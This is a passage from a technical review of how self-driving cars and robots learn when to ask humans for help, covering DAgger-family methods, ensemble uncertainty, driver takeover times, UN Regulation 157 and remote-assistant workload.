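*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much errors can compound. If a model chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it drives itself. Suppose a manoeuvre takes 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, and ε is 0.001. The bound is then 10 mistakes per manoeuvre. The car would average 0.1 mistakes if errors did not compound, and about 4.9 if it could never recover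 from its first error and got every later step wrong too.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which lets the model make its mistakes during training:

1. The expert drives, and the software trains a first model on the recording.
2. The model drives and gets into whatever situations its own errors lead to.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
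4. The software adds these answers to all the earlier examples, retrains the model and goes back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the main term in the bound falls from T²ε to uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches and u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert drives from then on. If an expert can correct any mistake within a few steps, u might be 3, and the bound in the example drops from 10 to 0.3. But u is large for a mistake the expert can't correct, such as pulling out into the path of a child, so the guarantee is much weaker for such mistakes.

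Ross and colleagues tried DAgger in a racing game where the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering. Training on more of the person's own laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each.

That is some 15,000 answers for one track, which is a lot to ask of a person. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, as happens in DAgger while the model is driving, and that constant answering soon exhausts them. Some versions of DAgger switch control between the model and the person at random. This can feel like a lag in the steering, which also makes the person's answers worse.

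### Who decides when the expert steps in

Later methods call on the expert only at certain moments. The person may watch and decide when to step in, or the software may decide. Four methods show the range:

| Method | The expert takes over when | Control returns when |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person judges that the car is in danger | The person judges that it is safe again |
| SafeDAgger | A second network predicts that the car's steering differs too much from the expert's | The network no longer predicts this |
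| EnsembleDAgger | The ensemble's average action differs too much from the expert's, or its members disagree too much | Both values are within their limits |
| ThriftyDAgger | The members of an ensemble disagree too much, or the estimated risk of failing the task is too high | The two actions nearly match and the risk is below its median |

In **SafeDAgger**, Zhang and Cho's method, the expert takes over when the car's steering is predicted to differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 (a squared difference of 0.0025), on their simulator's scale of −1 to 1. The rule ignores the brakes, so if a car should stop behind a school bus but drives straight on towards it, steering exactly as the expert would, the expert is never called.

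They tested the method in a racing simulator with 40 other cars on each training track. The expert was a rule-based program that knew the exact position of everything around it. After ordinary imitation learning, the car completed its test laps with this program taking over when called, which happened 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the car could complete the laps alone. Plain DAgger, which added the same number of examples but picked them at random, improved more slowly, so the faster improvement came from choosing the difficult moments. In one extra run, the second network predicted trouble a second ahead, with similar results. Unlike the program, a person would struggle to take over with only a second's notice. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2020) made the selection more specific by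 sorting the car's paths into types and calling the expert only for the types the car drove badly.

**EnsembleDAgger** (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) compares the car's action with the expert's to check whether they are close enough. Someone therefore has to supply actions even when the ensemble is confident, and drive when it isn't. This works in training if the expert is a program, but it can't help a car decide whether to call a person. Without the comparison, only the rule based on disagreement within the ensemble is left, which the car can compute by itself. Menda and colleagues found that disagreement alone trained a better model than the comparison alone, for the same loss of safety during training. They tested a simulated pendulum and a simulated running robot, not cars in traffic.

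**HG-DAgger** ("human-gated" DAgger) lets a person decide when to take over. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) had a car weave between stationary vehicles placed about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. The person took over when the car seemed to be in danger, drove until it was safe, and handed back control. Only this recovery driving was added to the training data, which began with 10,000 recorded actions and grew by up to 2,000 in each of five rounds.

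Kelly and colleagues also recorded how much the members of an ensemble disagreed each time the person took over, and used the average of the last quarter of these values as a threshold. In simulation, the trained car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started from positions where disagreement was below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started from similar positions where disagreement was above it. People's takeovers can therefore help to set a threshold for asking, although Kelly and colleagues used theirs only to assess the finished model. They also tested the method on a real car with simulated obstacles. The car had no collisions with their method and one each with DAgger and plain imitation, but they caution that this is too little driving to be statistically meaningful. They also say the method does not suit tasks in which people cannot spot danger and react quickly.

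**ThriftyDAgger** (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the user choose the share of moments in which the robot may ask for help. If the user chooses 1%, the software sets the thresholds for novelty and risk at the levels that only 1% of past scores exceeded. It estimates risk as 1 minus the probability of completing the task, with later success counting for less. Since either score can trigger a request, the total can exceed the chosen share. In one test, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of moments and risk in 0.79%.

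A budget makes staffing predictable, but it fixes how often the robot asks, whether or not asking is worthwhile. At the earlier rate of 1 scene in 10,000 needing help, a 1% budget means about a hundred requests for each such scene.

Hoque and colleagues tested the method on robots that thread a ring over a peg. A robot trained this way succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when the person had chosen when to step in during training and 24 with SafeDAgger. The person performed about 44 actions per successful training attempt, roughly twice as many as with either of the other methods, but stepped in less often and for longer each time.

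Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots. When the robots used ThriftyDAgger to ask for help, they completed 9.2 tasks per session with 7.9 interventions, and people played a card-matching game between requests. When people had to watch all three robots and decide when to intervene, the robots completed 5.1 tasks with 10.6 interventions. SafeDAgger did worst, with 3.0 completed tasks and 22.1 interventions. This suggests that well-chosen requests can work better than constant human monitoring when one person supervises several machines, as a remote assistant might. However, a car waiting for help could block a road, unlike a robot arm.

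### Choosing a path when the models disagree

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) used an ensemble of models both to choose the car's path and to decide when to ask. They call the planning method robust imitative planning. Each model k scores a path y by its log-likelihood, log q_k(y | x), which measures how likely an expert would be to take that path in scene x. The model computes this score by estimating the likelihood of each position given the scene and the earlier positions, then adding the logarithms of these likelihoods.

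The sign of an unfamiliar scene is the variance of these scores across the models:

u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)]

This measures uncertainty about one particular path, whereas mutual information describes a prediction as a whole. For example, the models can disagree about passing the bus but agree about waiting behind it.

The car then has to choose a path despite the disagreement. The worst-case version looks at the lowest score that any model gives each path, and picks the path for which this is highest. The averaging version picks the path with the highest average score. Both also favour paths that end near the car's goal. The following invented scores for three models show the difference, ignoring the goal:

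| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the bus | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5 | −12 | 24.7 |
| Wait behind it | −6 | −5 | −7 | −6 | −7 | 0.7 |

A car that used only model 1 would pass. The averaging version would also pass, because −5 is higher than −6, but the worst-case version would wait. Averaging still gives some protection, because one very low score can outweigh two high ones. If model 3 had scored passing at −16, the average would have been −6.3 and the averaging version would have waited too. Neither version guards against the delivery-van mistake if all three models share it.

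The planner starts with a path and adjusts it repeatedly to improve the score. Filos and colleagues also tried having it choose from a library of 64 stored paths, which was 20 times faster and did just as well in familiar scenes but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones.

### Roundabouts, hills and odd turns

To test the method, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of tasks in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained every model on drives through one simulated town and tested it on kinds of road missing from that town. They ran each route ten times from varied starting conditions. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation. They mainly compared the method with an earlier imitative model, which scores paths the same way but uses a single network.

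| Task | Earlier imitative model | Averaging version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| Hills | 70% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Abnormal turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Busy town | 47% | 65% | 63% |

The gains are substantial, but they come from few runs. The roundabout tests had 50 runs on only five routes, so success rates of 42% and 20% mean 21 and 10 successes. The worst-case car still failed on most of its roundabout runs.

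The improvement seems to come from caution, not just from having several models. When Filos and colleagues used the same ensemble optimistically, choosing the path with the highest score from any single model, the car succeeded on only 6% of roundabout runs, fewer than the single network did. Better perception did not solve the problem either. A rival system that received exact positions from the simulator instead of sensor data succeeded on 65% of runs in the busy town but failed on every roundabout.

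A higher success rate did not always mean fewer violations. On abnormal turns, the averaging version committed 7.9 per kilometre and the earlier model 5.6, though both figures varied widely. On hills, the averaging version committed clearly fewer, 0.3 per kilometre against 6.9.

Filos and colleagues also compared the planned paths with those human drivers took in recorded traffic in Boston. The worst-case version's paths were on average 3.3 metres from the driver's, compared with 3.6 metres for the earlier model. The researchers could not control how the recordings were divided for training and testing, so this comparison does not show how well the method works in unfamiliar scenes.

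Roundabouts, hills and odd turns are unfamiliar because of the shape of the road. A car that gets through a strange roundabout can choose a path there, but it may still be unable to tell a parked bus from one that is loading children.

Filos and colleagues tested whether the variance could predict failure. For each method, they collected 50 scenes in which the car went on to crash and looked at its uncertainty four seconds before impact, an interval based on research into how long unalerted drivers take to brake. They concluded that the variance was a useful detector but the single model's likelihood score was not. They set the threshold for asking to give a chosen rate of missed failures, which does not control the number of false alarms.

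### An expert that never tires

In the adaptive version, the car asks for help when cautious planning is not enough. It plans a path and calculates its variance. If the variance exceeds the threshold, the car asks an expert for a path and follows it. The software stores the scene and the answer, updates the models during the drive, and plans again. On the CARNOVEL tasks where the ordinary versions had done worst, the success rate rose as the expert gave more answers.

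The expert was CARLA's autopilot, a rule-based program built into the simulator. It answers within the same time step, however often the car asks, and it doesn't get tired or lose concentration. Delay therefore counts for almost nothing in the rule for asking, and there is little doubt about the quality of the answer. Because asking such an expert is nearly always worthwhile, the experiment shows that the models can learn from good answers but not whether the car asked at the right times. The same autopilot had also produced the original training drives, so the new answers were consistent with the old ones. Two human drivers might take different lines round the same roundabout, and a model trained on both could learn something in between.

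Filos and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the learning. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses part of what it knew when it learns something new. For example, a car might get better at roundabouts but worse at ordinary junctions. DAgger limits this by retraining on all the old and new examples, which takes too long to do during a trip. The other weakness is that the method uses data inefficiently. The model may need many answers about school buses before its behaviour changes, while a person would expect one explanation to be enough.

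Another drawback is that the car checks the variance only for the path it has chosen, and the worst-case version tends to choose paths on which the models agree. In the invented example, with a threshold of 10, the averaging car would choose to pass, find a variance of 24.7, and ask, while the worst-case car would choose to wait, find a variance of 0.7, and not ask. Waiting is safe if the bus is loading, but if the bus is parked for the afternoon, the car could sit behind it indefinitely without asking for help. A cautious planner therefore needs a second trigger for asking, such as a lack of progress.

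### People supervising a simulated car

Human helpers are slower and less consistent than an autopilot. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had people supervise a learning car in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic and obstacles. The supervisor kept both hands on a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. Their method, HACO, learns from these takeovers instead of a score for good driving. When the person takes over, the model learns to assign the person's action a higher value than its own. Otherwise, it is free to explore. It also receives a penalty for causing a takeover, which is larger the more its action differed from the person's.

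A training session covered 30,000 steps in about 50 minutes. The person drove for 8,316 of these steps, or roughly 14 minutes, and watched for the rest. The car had about 30 collisions during training. The best comparison method learned by trial and error, with a penalty for collisions and no human help. It needed a million steps and had about 2,770 collisions.

Once trained, the two cars drove about equally well. On new roads, the HACO car completed 83% of its trips, with 0.79 collisions per trip, and the car trained without human help completed 82%, with 0.73. A human driver completed 98%, with 0.16. In this experiment, human help made learning much faster and safer but did not make the finished car safer. HACO also learned faster in CARLA, where it reached a 35% success rate after 8,000 steps, while a trial-and-error method took 500,000 steps to reach the same rate. HACO also had far fewer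 violations in the final CARLA test, 12 compared with 81.

Li, Peng and Zhou also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the penalty for takeovers, the car learned to head for the edge of the road, since this made the person take over and drive well. When tested alone, it never completed a trip. Any car that learns when to ask will learn to hand over all the time if handing over leads to better driving and carries no penalty.

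Another version gave the same penalty for every takeover, regardless of what the car had been doing, and the car learned not to move. People tend to step in a moment late, by which time the car may already be correcting its mistake, so a fixed penalty can punish the correction. Comparing the car's action with the person's reduces this problem. In a third variation, the person took over less often but for longer, and the success rate fell to 40%.

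HG-DAgger had a success rate of only 4% in the same simulator, despite its good results among stationary cars. Most of these comparisons were single runs, and each experiment had one human supervisor, so differences between supervisors could have affected the results. The supervisors also rested for at least three hours after each session of about an hour. Because they usually rescued the car by slowing down, it learned to drive slowly and to give way often at intersections, which is appropriate near a school bus but would hold up traffic elsewhere.

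Later work has tried to reduce the human effort. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reported 7,759 human interventions with its method and 8,369 with HACO, a modest saving given that each figure had a standard deviation of around 450. Another successor, proxy value propagation, spreads the values it learns from a person's takeovers to the moments when the car was driving alone. But the person still has to watch the whole time, as Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) point out in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*.

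### Learning when to ask

Cai and colleagues wanted the car to ask for help when a watching person would have stepped in. In their adaptive intervention mechanism, a person first supervises the car and takes over as usual. A network learns from these takeovers to score the car's intended actions. The target score is −1 for the person's action, and +1 for the car's action if the two were very different. Training also pulls each moment's score towards a slightly reduced version of the highest score at the next moment, so high scores spread back to the moments before a mistake. The car asks for help when the score passes a threshold, and takes back control when its intended action is close to the person's again.

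As the car improves, more of its actions match the person's, the scores fall, and it asks less often. A fixed limit on an ensemble's disagreement doesn't adapt this way. Cai and colleagues show two moments in MetaDrive where such a limit failed. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right and the person wanted to intervene, but the disagreement stayed below the limit. In the other, the car was handling a curve well, but the disagreement was high enough to trigger a request. They chose these moments to support their argument, but the first is still a rare direct example of an uncertainty score staying too low when another driver caused trouble.

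Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in the burden of human takeovers and in learning efficiency. Their method also avoids training an ensemble. But like the detectors trained on disengagements, it learns only from situations in which someone has already taken over. It may work best for reducing needless requests in familiar traffic, with a separate safeguard for new kinds of scenes.

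A robot that learns to ask for help whenever a person would step in can make useless requests, because people sometimes step in when it doesn't help. Jiang and colleagues' exploring robot instead learned from the results of help in 134 simulated missions. A request earned a large reward if the robot explored more ground after someone intervened. An unanswered request was penalised if the robot then made progress anyway, and rewarded if it stayed stuck.

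Under the fixed rule used for comparison, the robot asked for help when it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or explored nothing new in 10 seconds. In simulation, the learned system shortened the average recovery after a request from 71 to 29 seconds with expert-like helpers, and from 101 to 41 seconds with novice-like ones. The simulated helpers were modelled on data from 27 people and always responded immediately.

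The study with a real robot removed that assumption. In ten-minute sessions, people and robot together explored 569 square metres without any requests, 596 with the fixed rule and 678 with the learned system. Participants' workload ratings on a standard questionnaire fell from 52 without requests to 44 with the fixed rule and 39 with the learned system. Recovery took 11 seconds on average with the learned system and 14 with the fixed rule, a difference that was not statistically significant. A car at 50 km/h travels about 150 metres in 11 seconds, so it would have to ask much earlier or stop first.

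A stuck robot sometimes frees itself, so Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the help made the difference. They took 40 moments from the simulation and replayed each one once with help and once without. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help. Engineers could use the same kind of replay to estimate the two probabilities in the rule for asking. They would run a difficult traffic scene many times with the car acting alone and many times with real people answering its query, and count the errors in each. The simulated traffic would have to react to the car as real drivers do, and the answers would have to be as late and as often wrong as they are on the road.

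## Studies of drivers, passengers and remote staff

The value of a query depends on how soon the person answers and how often the answer is wrong. Researchers have measured response times in detail, mostly with drivers in simulators. They have measured the quality of the response much less often, even though a driver can hold the wheel and look at a hazard without realising they need to act.

### How long drivers take to respond

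Takeover time usually means the time from a request to take over, or an event that calls for action, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

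Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what makes people faster or slower:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time allowed, instead of less | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
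| Sound or vibration, instead of a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

The rows for closed eyes, traffic and the type of alert each rest on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover times depend on when drivers choose to act as well as how fast they can. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when drivers could foresee no collision. A driver with half a minute to spare may finish reading a paragraph first. It is therefore risky to plan routine handovers using times from emergency experiments, or to plan for emergencies using times from routine handovers.

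Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine, non-emergency handovers. Twenty-six people sat in a simulator and either monitored the system or read a newspaper while the car drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h). When the car asked them to take control, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, or about 60 to 800 metres of travel at that speed. Responses were slower and more varied when people had been reading. The requests came only 30 to 45 seconds apart, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), so even the slowest responses did not follow hours of uneventful travel.

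The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but the average takeover time doesn't show how slow they are. In Zhang and colleagues' data, conditions with a longer mean takeover time also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82). Martens and Zhang (2020) add in their lecture slides, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that the analysis covered only the speed of takeovers, not their quality.

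### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel long before they understand the traffic. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites an earlier simulator study in which drivers looked up from another task about 0.5 seconds after a request to take over, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds.

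Lu and colleagues tested how viewing time affects people's understanding of the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated videos of a three-lane highway, seen from the driver's position, with four or six other cars. Each video lasted 1 to 20 seconds. Participants then placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Their sense of the layout stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

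| What the person has done | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Looked up | 0.5 s |
| Put hands on the wheel | 1.5 s |
| Checked a mirror | 3 s |
| Grasped where the other cars are | 7–12 s |
| Judged their relative speeds | 20 s or more |

The last two rows are viewing times from a laboratory task, so the table combines different experiments. The participants were young, with an average age of 25, and the cars in the videos kept constant speeds and never changed lanes. Drivers would probably take longer to understand real traffic, though they don't need to locate every car correctly to drive safely.

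Experiments with hidden hazards have found similar times. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), people in a simulator did another task for more than a minute without looking at the road, then resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a potential hazard. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than the group with 4 seconds. People resuming control needed at least 8 seconds to notice a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as those drivers did.

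In *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, a study by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, people playing a tablet game looked at 29% of latent hazards when they had 4 seconds' warning and 47% when they had 6. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain awareness.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 100 metres in seven seconds. If it hands over control 30 metres behind the school bus, the driver has time to brake but probably not to work out why the traffic is passing. Braking is a good response there, but it would be a poor one on a fast road with a lorry close behind. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake and then could do nothing more to avoid a collision.

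The danger can also grow after a driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary roads. The cars had Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but which the driver must supervise. Wang and Zhou examined time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a gap of 30 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives 3 seconds.

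In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This is partly because the gap keeps shrinking until the car has slowed to the speed of the vehicle ahead. The recordings cannot show whether the cars would have fared better with the assistance left on. However, because the time to collision can keep falling after the driver touches the pedal, an engineer who counts a takeover as safe at that point will stop measuring too early.

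### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a minimum time for drivers of private cars with automated lane keeping to respond. It allows these systems to drive at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between directions. When the driver must take over, the system issues a "transition demand" with a visual signal and either a sound or vibration, and must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system may begin stopping the car, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand started.

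Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time and about enough to grasp the layout of traffic. But Lu and colleagues' participants had 20 seconds to judge relative speeds, and the slowest response in Eriksson and Stanton's study took 25.7 seconds. So a driver who takes control within the ten-second limit may not yet know whether the next lane is clear.

The rule is less harsh than the comparison suggests, because the system must keep driving during those ten seconds. When it then begins to stop the car, it should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h, stopping within that limit takes at least nine more seconds, and the driver can still take over during that time. A driver who responds late on a motorway therefore takes over a car that is slowing down, possibly in its own lane.

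Two exceptions weaken this protection. After a severe failure, the system may begin the stop immediately. The system must also give notice of a planned event, such as the motorway exit, early enough to stop beforehand, but it can announce an unplanned event, such as road works or a fallen load, only once its sensors detect it. By then, the car may have less than ten seconds of usable road left.

Some cars give almost no warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests in which two cars drifted out of their lanes when their systems reached their limits. One car asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both warnings were shorter than the fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection.

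Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed time limit for taking over suits every driver and scene. Results improve as drivers get more time than they need, but worsen when the time is too long, partly because a driver who sees no problem may take an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long the driver will take in the current situation and add a buffer. They say this approach needs further research, and the learned model making the prediction could also fail in unfamiliar scenes.

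Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that someone is available to drive, by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Before letting a steering input override the system, the car checks whether the driver is attentive, for example by looking mainly at the road. None of these checks measures whether the driver has understood the scene. A separate draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems may eventually apply in place of Regulation 157 in some cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new regulation.

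### Watching a car that seldom fails

A safety driver's job is to watch, so in principle they don't need a warning. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about industrial plants and aircraft, explains why people do this job badly. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle the parts they couldn't automate. The operator gets less practice at the task but has to do it when conditions are at their worst. Bainbridge also cited research suggesting that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

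That research goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth (1948), who wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. People spent two hours watching a pointer tick around a blank dial and reporting its rare jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

Failures of a good automated car are much rarer than Mackworth's double jumps. If 1 three-second scene in 10,000 needs a person, as in the earlier example, a safety driver encounters one such scene in about eight hours. If a car makes a serious error every 10 hours and the safety driver misses 10% of them, one error goes uncorrected every 100 hours. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, but the driver has less to watch for and becomes inattentive enough to miss half the errors, the figure improves only to one every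 200 hours. These numbers are invented, and nobody has established how a car's reliability affects the driver's miss rate, but assessing safety requires multiplying the car's error rate by that miss rate.

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not always make them intervene in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

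With 76 drivers, the true crash rate could be from about 19% to 39%. The figure also combines crashes into cars with crashes into bags, and a driver might reasonably decide that a bag isn't worth swerving for. But Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to drivers seeing the object and expecting the car to deal with it. Eye-tracking cameras cannot detect that expectation. A safety driver behind the school bus could similarly see the children's feet and assume that the car had detected them too.

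People can quickly come to trust an automated car. In *Do you trust me?*, an experimenter hidden in the rear seat acted as the automated system. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants didn't intervene when the car suddenly swerved to avoid a hazard. This is better evidence of trust than of poor judgement, because letting the car finish a good manoeuvre may well have been the right decision.

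Attention can also drift without a phone or newspaper. According to the evidence reviewed in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, minds wander during monotonous supervision. Phones make it worse. The safety driver in a fatal Uber crash in 2018 had been watching a programme on a phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*. Shorter shifts and a second person in the car are obvious countermeasures, but few employers would pay for the three hours or more of rest that the supervisors in Li, Peng and Zhou's study took after each session.

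### Remote staff at a screen

Lu and colleagues' experiment is also relevant to remote assistants, since its participants sat at a monitor and had to make sense of traffic they had not been following. If assistants perform similarly, they would need 7 to 12 seconds to see where everything is and more than 20 to judge the other vehicles' speeds. Rewinding the footage would help them judge speeds but take more time.

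This favours questions about things that stand still. A person can answer "Is the bus door open?" after one look at one place, provided the camera can see it. Answering "Is the gap in the next lane big enough?" requires judging speed, which is the judgement people are slowest to form, and the gap will have changed by the time they reply.

Network delay affects remote driving much more than answering a car's questions remotely. Neumeier and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, had 28 people drive a simulated car with a lag between their actions and what they saw. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse. At 50 km/h, the car moves just over four metres in that time, so a remote driver is reacting to a position the car has already left. For someone who takes seven seconds to answer a question, another 0.3 seconds hardly matters. The total delay matters more,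 because a car still travelling at 50 km/h would move about 100 metres before the answer arrived.

Remote driving also demands continuous attention to one car, whereas an assistant can serve several in turn. But after each switch, the assistant has to work out where everything is around the new car. If this takes the first 7 to 12 seconds of a one-minute query, it takes up between 12% and 20% of the assistant's working time.

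Queues add to the delay. Suppose one assistant covers 20 cars, and each car asks for help at random, about once an hour, with each request taking a minute on average. The assistant is busy a third of the time. The standard formula for a single queue with variable handling times gives an average wait of 30 seconds before the assistant looks at a request. With 40 cars, the assistant is busy two-thirds of the time and the average wait quadruples to two minutes. The formula assumes that requests are independent, so it underestimates the wait during a power cut or a storm, when many cars ask at once.

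Too few requests would also be a problem, because an assistant who receives one an hour would struggle to stay alert, the difficulty Bainbridge described. The workload has to be high enough to keep the person alert but leave room for a sudden rush. The choice of requests matters too. In experiments by Hoque and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, people got more done when the robots asked selectively, but neither experiment tested whether people can judge what a bus driver or pedestrian intends.

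The chance of an error after the car asks, h, remains poorly measured for remote assistants and cannot be estimated from response times or workload ratings. An experiment could measure it by showing assistants the camera views the car would send, including scenes in which the obvious answer is wrong, and counting errors separately for each type of question.

### What passengers can contribute

A passenger has been present throughout but may not have been watching the road. In many driverless vehicles, passengers have no steering wheel or pedals, so they can at most answer a question or press a stop button. Some passengers will be asleep, drunk or too young to be asked.

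There is little direct evidence on whether passengers can judge a traffic scene. Roy and colleagues collected instructions from drivers who watched recordings, but they tested the driving models instead of the instructions. Winter and colleagues found that frequent explanations overwhelm people, which suggests that a car should ask a passenger only one short question.

Results from drivers give a rough idea of how quickly passengers might respond. Drivers who had closed their eyes beforehand took 1.19 seconds longer to take over, even though they knew the car might ask them to. A sleeping passenger with no such duty would surely take much longer. A passenger looking up from a phone would need several seconds to get oriented, like the participants in Lu and colleagues' study.

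A passenger may be unwilling to take responsibility for sending the car past a school bus, or may say "go" because they have a train to catch. Neither motive applies to a safety driver in the same way. But even someone who can't drive can usefully report "I can see children." The car should use what passengers report seeing but leave the decision about passing to its own software or to trained staff.

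### Whether it helps to show the car's uncertainty

Displaying the car's uncertainty could prepare people before the car asks for help. Helldin and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving*, tested this on 59 drivers in a simulator with snowy conditions. Only one group had a display that continuously showed how well the car could cope. Drivers with the display took over faster when needed, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which was appropriate because it couldn't always cope.

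Other studies are less favourable. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) summarises research in which such displays increased mental workload and drivers disagreed sharply about whether they wanted them. Showing low confidence reduced trust and made the system harder to use.

In Luo and colleagues' own experiment, 26 pedestrians in virtual reality crossed a street at night in front of a car that either displayed its confidence as 90% or 20%, or indicated it by braking smoothly or jerkily. They found the percentages clearer than the movements. They also viewed the car more positively when it showed high confidence, which is no advantage when that confidence is misplaced. Because the car always stopped, the experiment couldn't show whether the display led anyone to make a safer decision.

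The main limitation of any uncertainty display is that it can show only the uncertainty that the software calculates. With the interaction model trained on delivery vans, the display would show 96% confidence that the bus is parked, which might reassure a worried safety driver. A display calibrated on ordinary traffic could do the most harm in unfamiliar scenes.

People may also ignore warnings that are often false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were true between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. About 90% of the participants responded roughly as often as the alarms were true. If people did the same with the earlier example's hypothetical detector, whose alarms are right 0.94% of the time, they would respond to about one alarm in a hundred. This extrapolates well beyond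 the range tested. A remote assistant whose job is to answer every query also can't ignore one, but can answer without looking properly, which is harder for an employer to notice than an ignored query.

A car could show low-level uncertainty on the screen only when it affects the next manoeuvre, and name the doubtful item with a message such as "Can't see bus door". A percentage would alert the driver too, but naming the object also makes it clear where to look. That should save some of the seconds drivers spend getting oriented, though this comparison needs testing.

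### Whether a proposed answer biases the reply

Remote interfaces often suggest an answer or a plan, because approving one takes less time than working it out, but people may approve a wrong suggestion. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students using the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to point out, while those without it missed 3%. Many also followed the aid's advice when it was wrong, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

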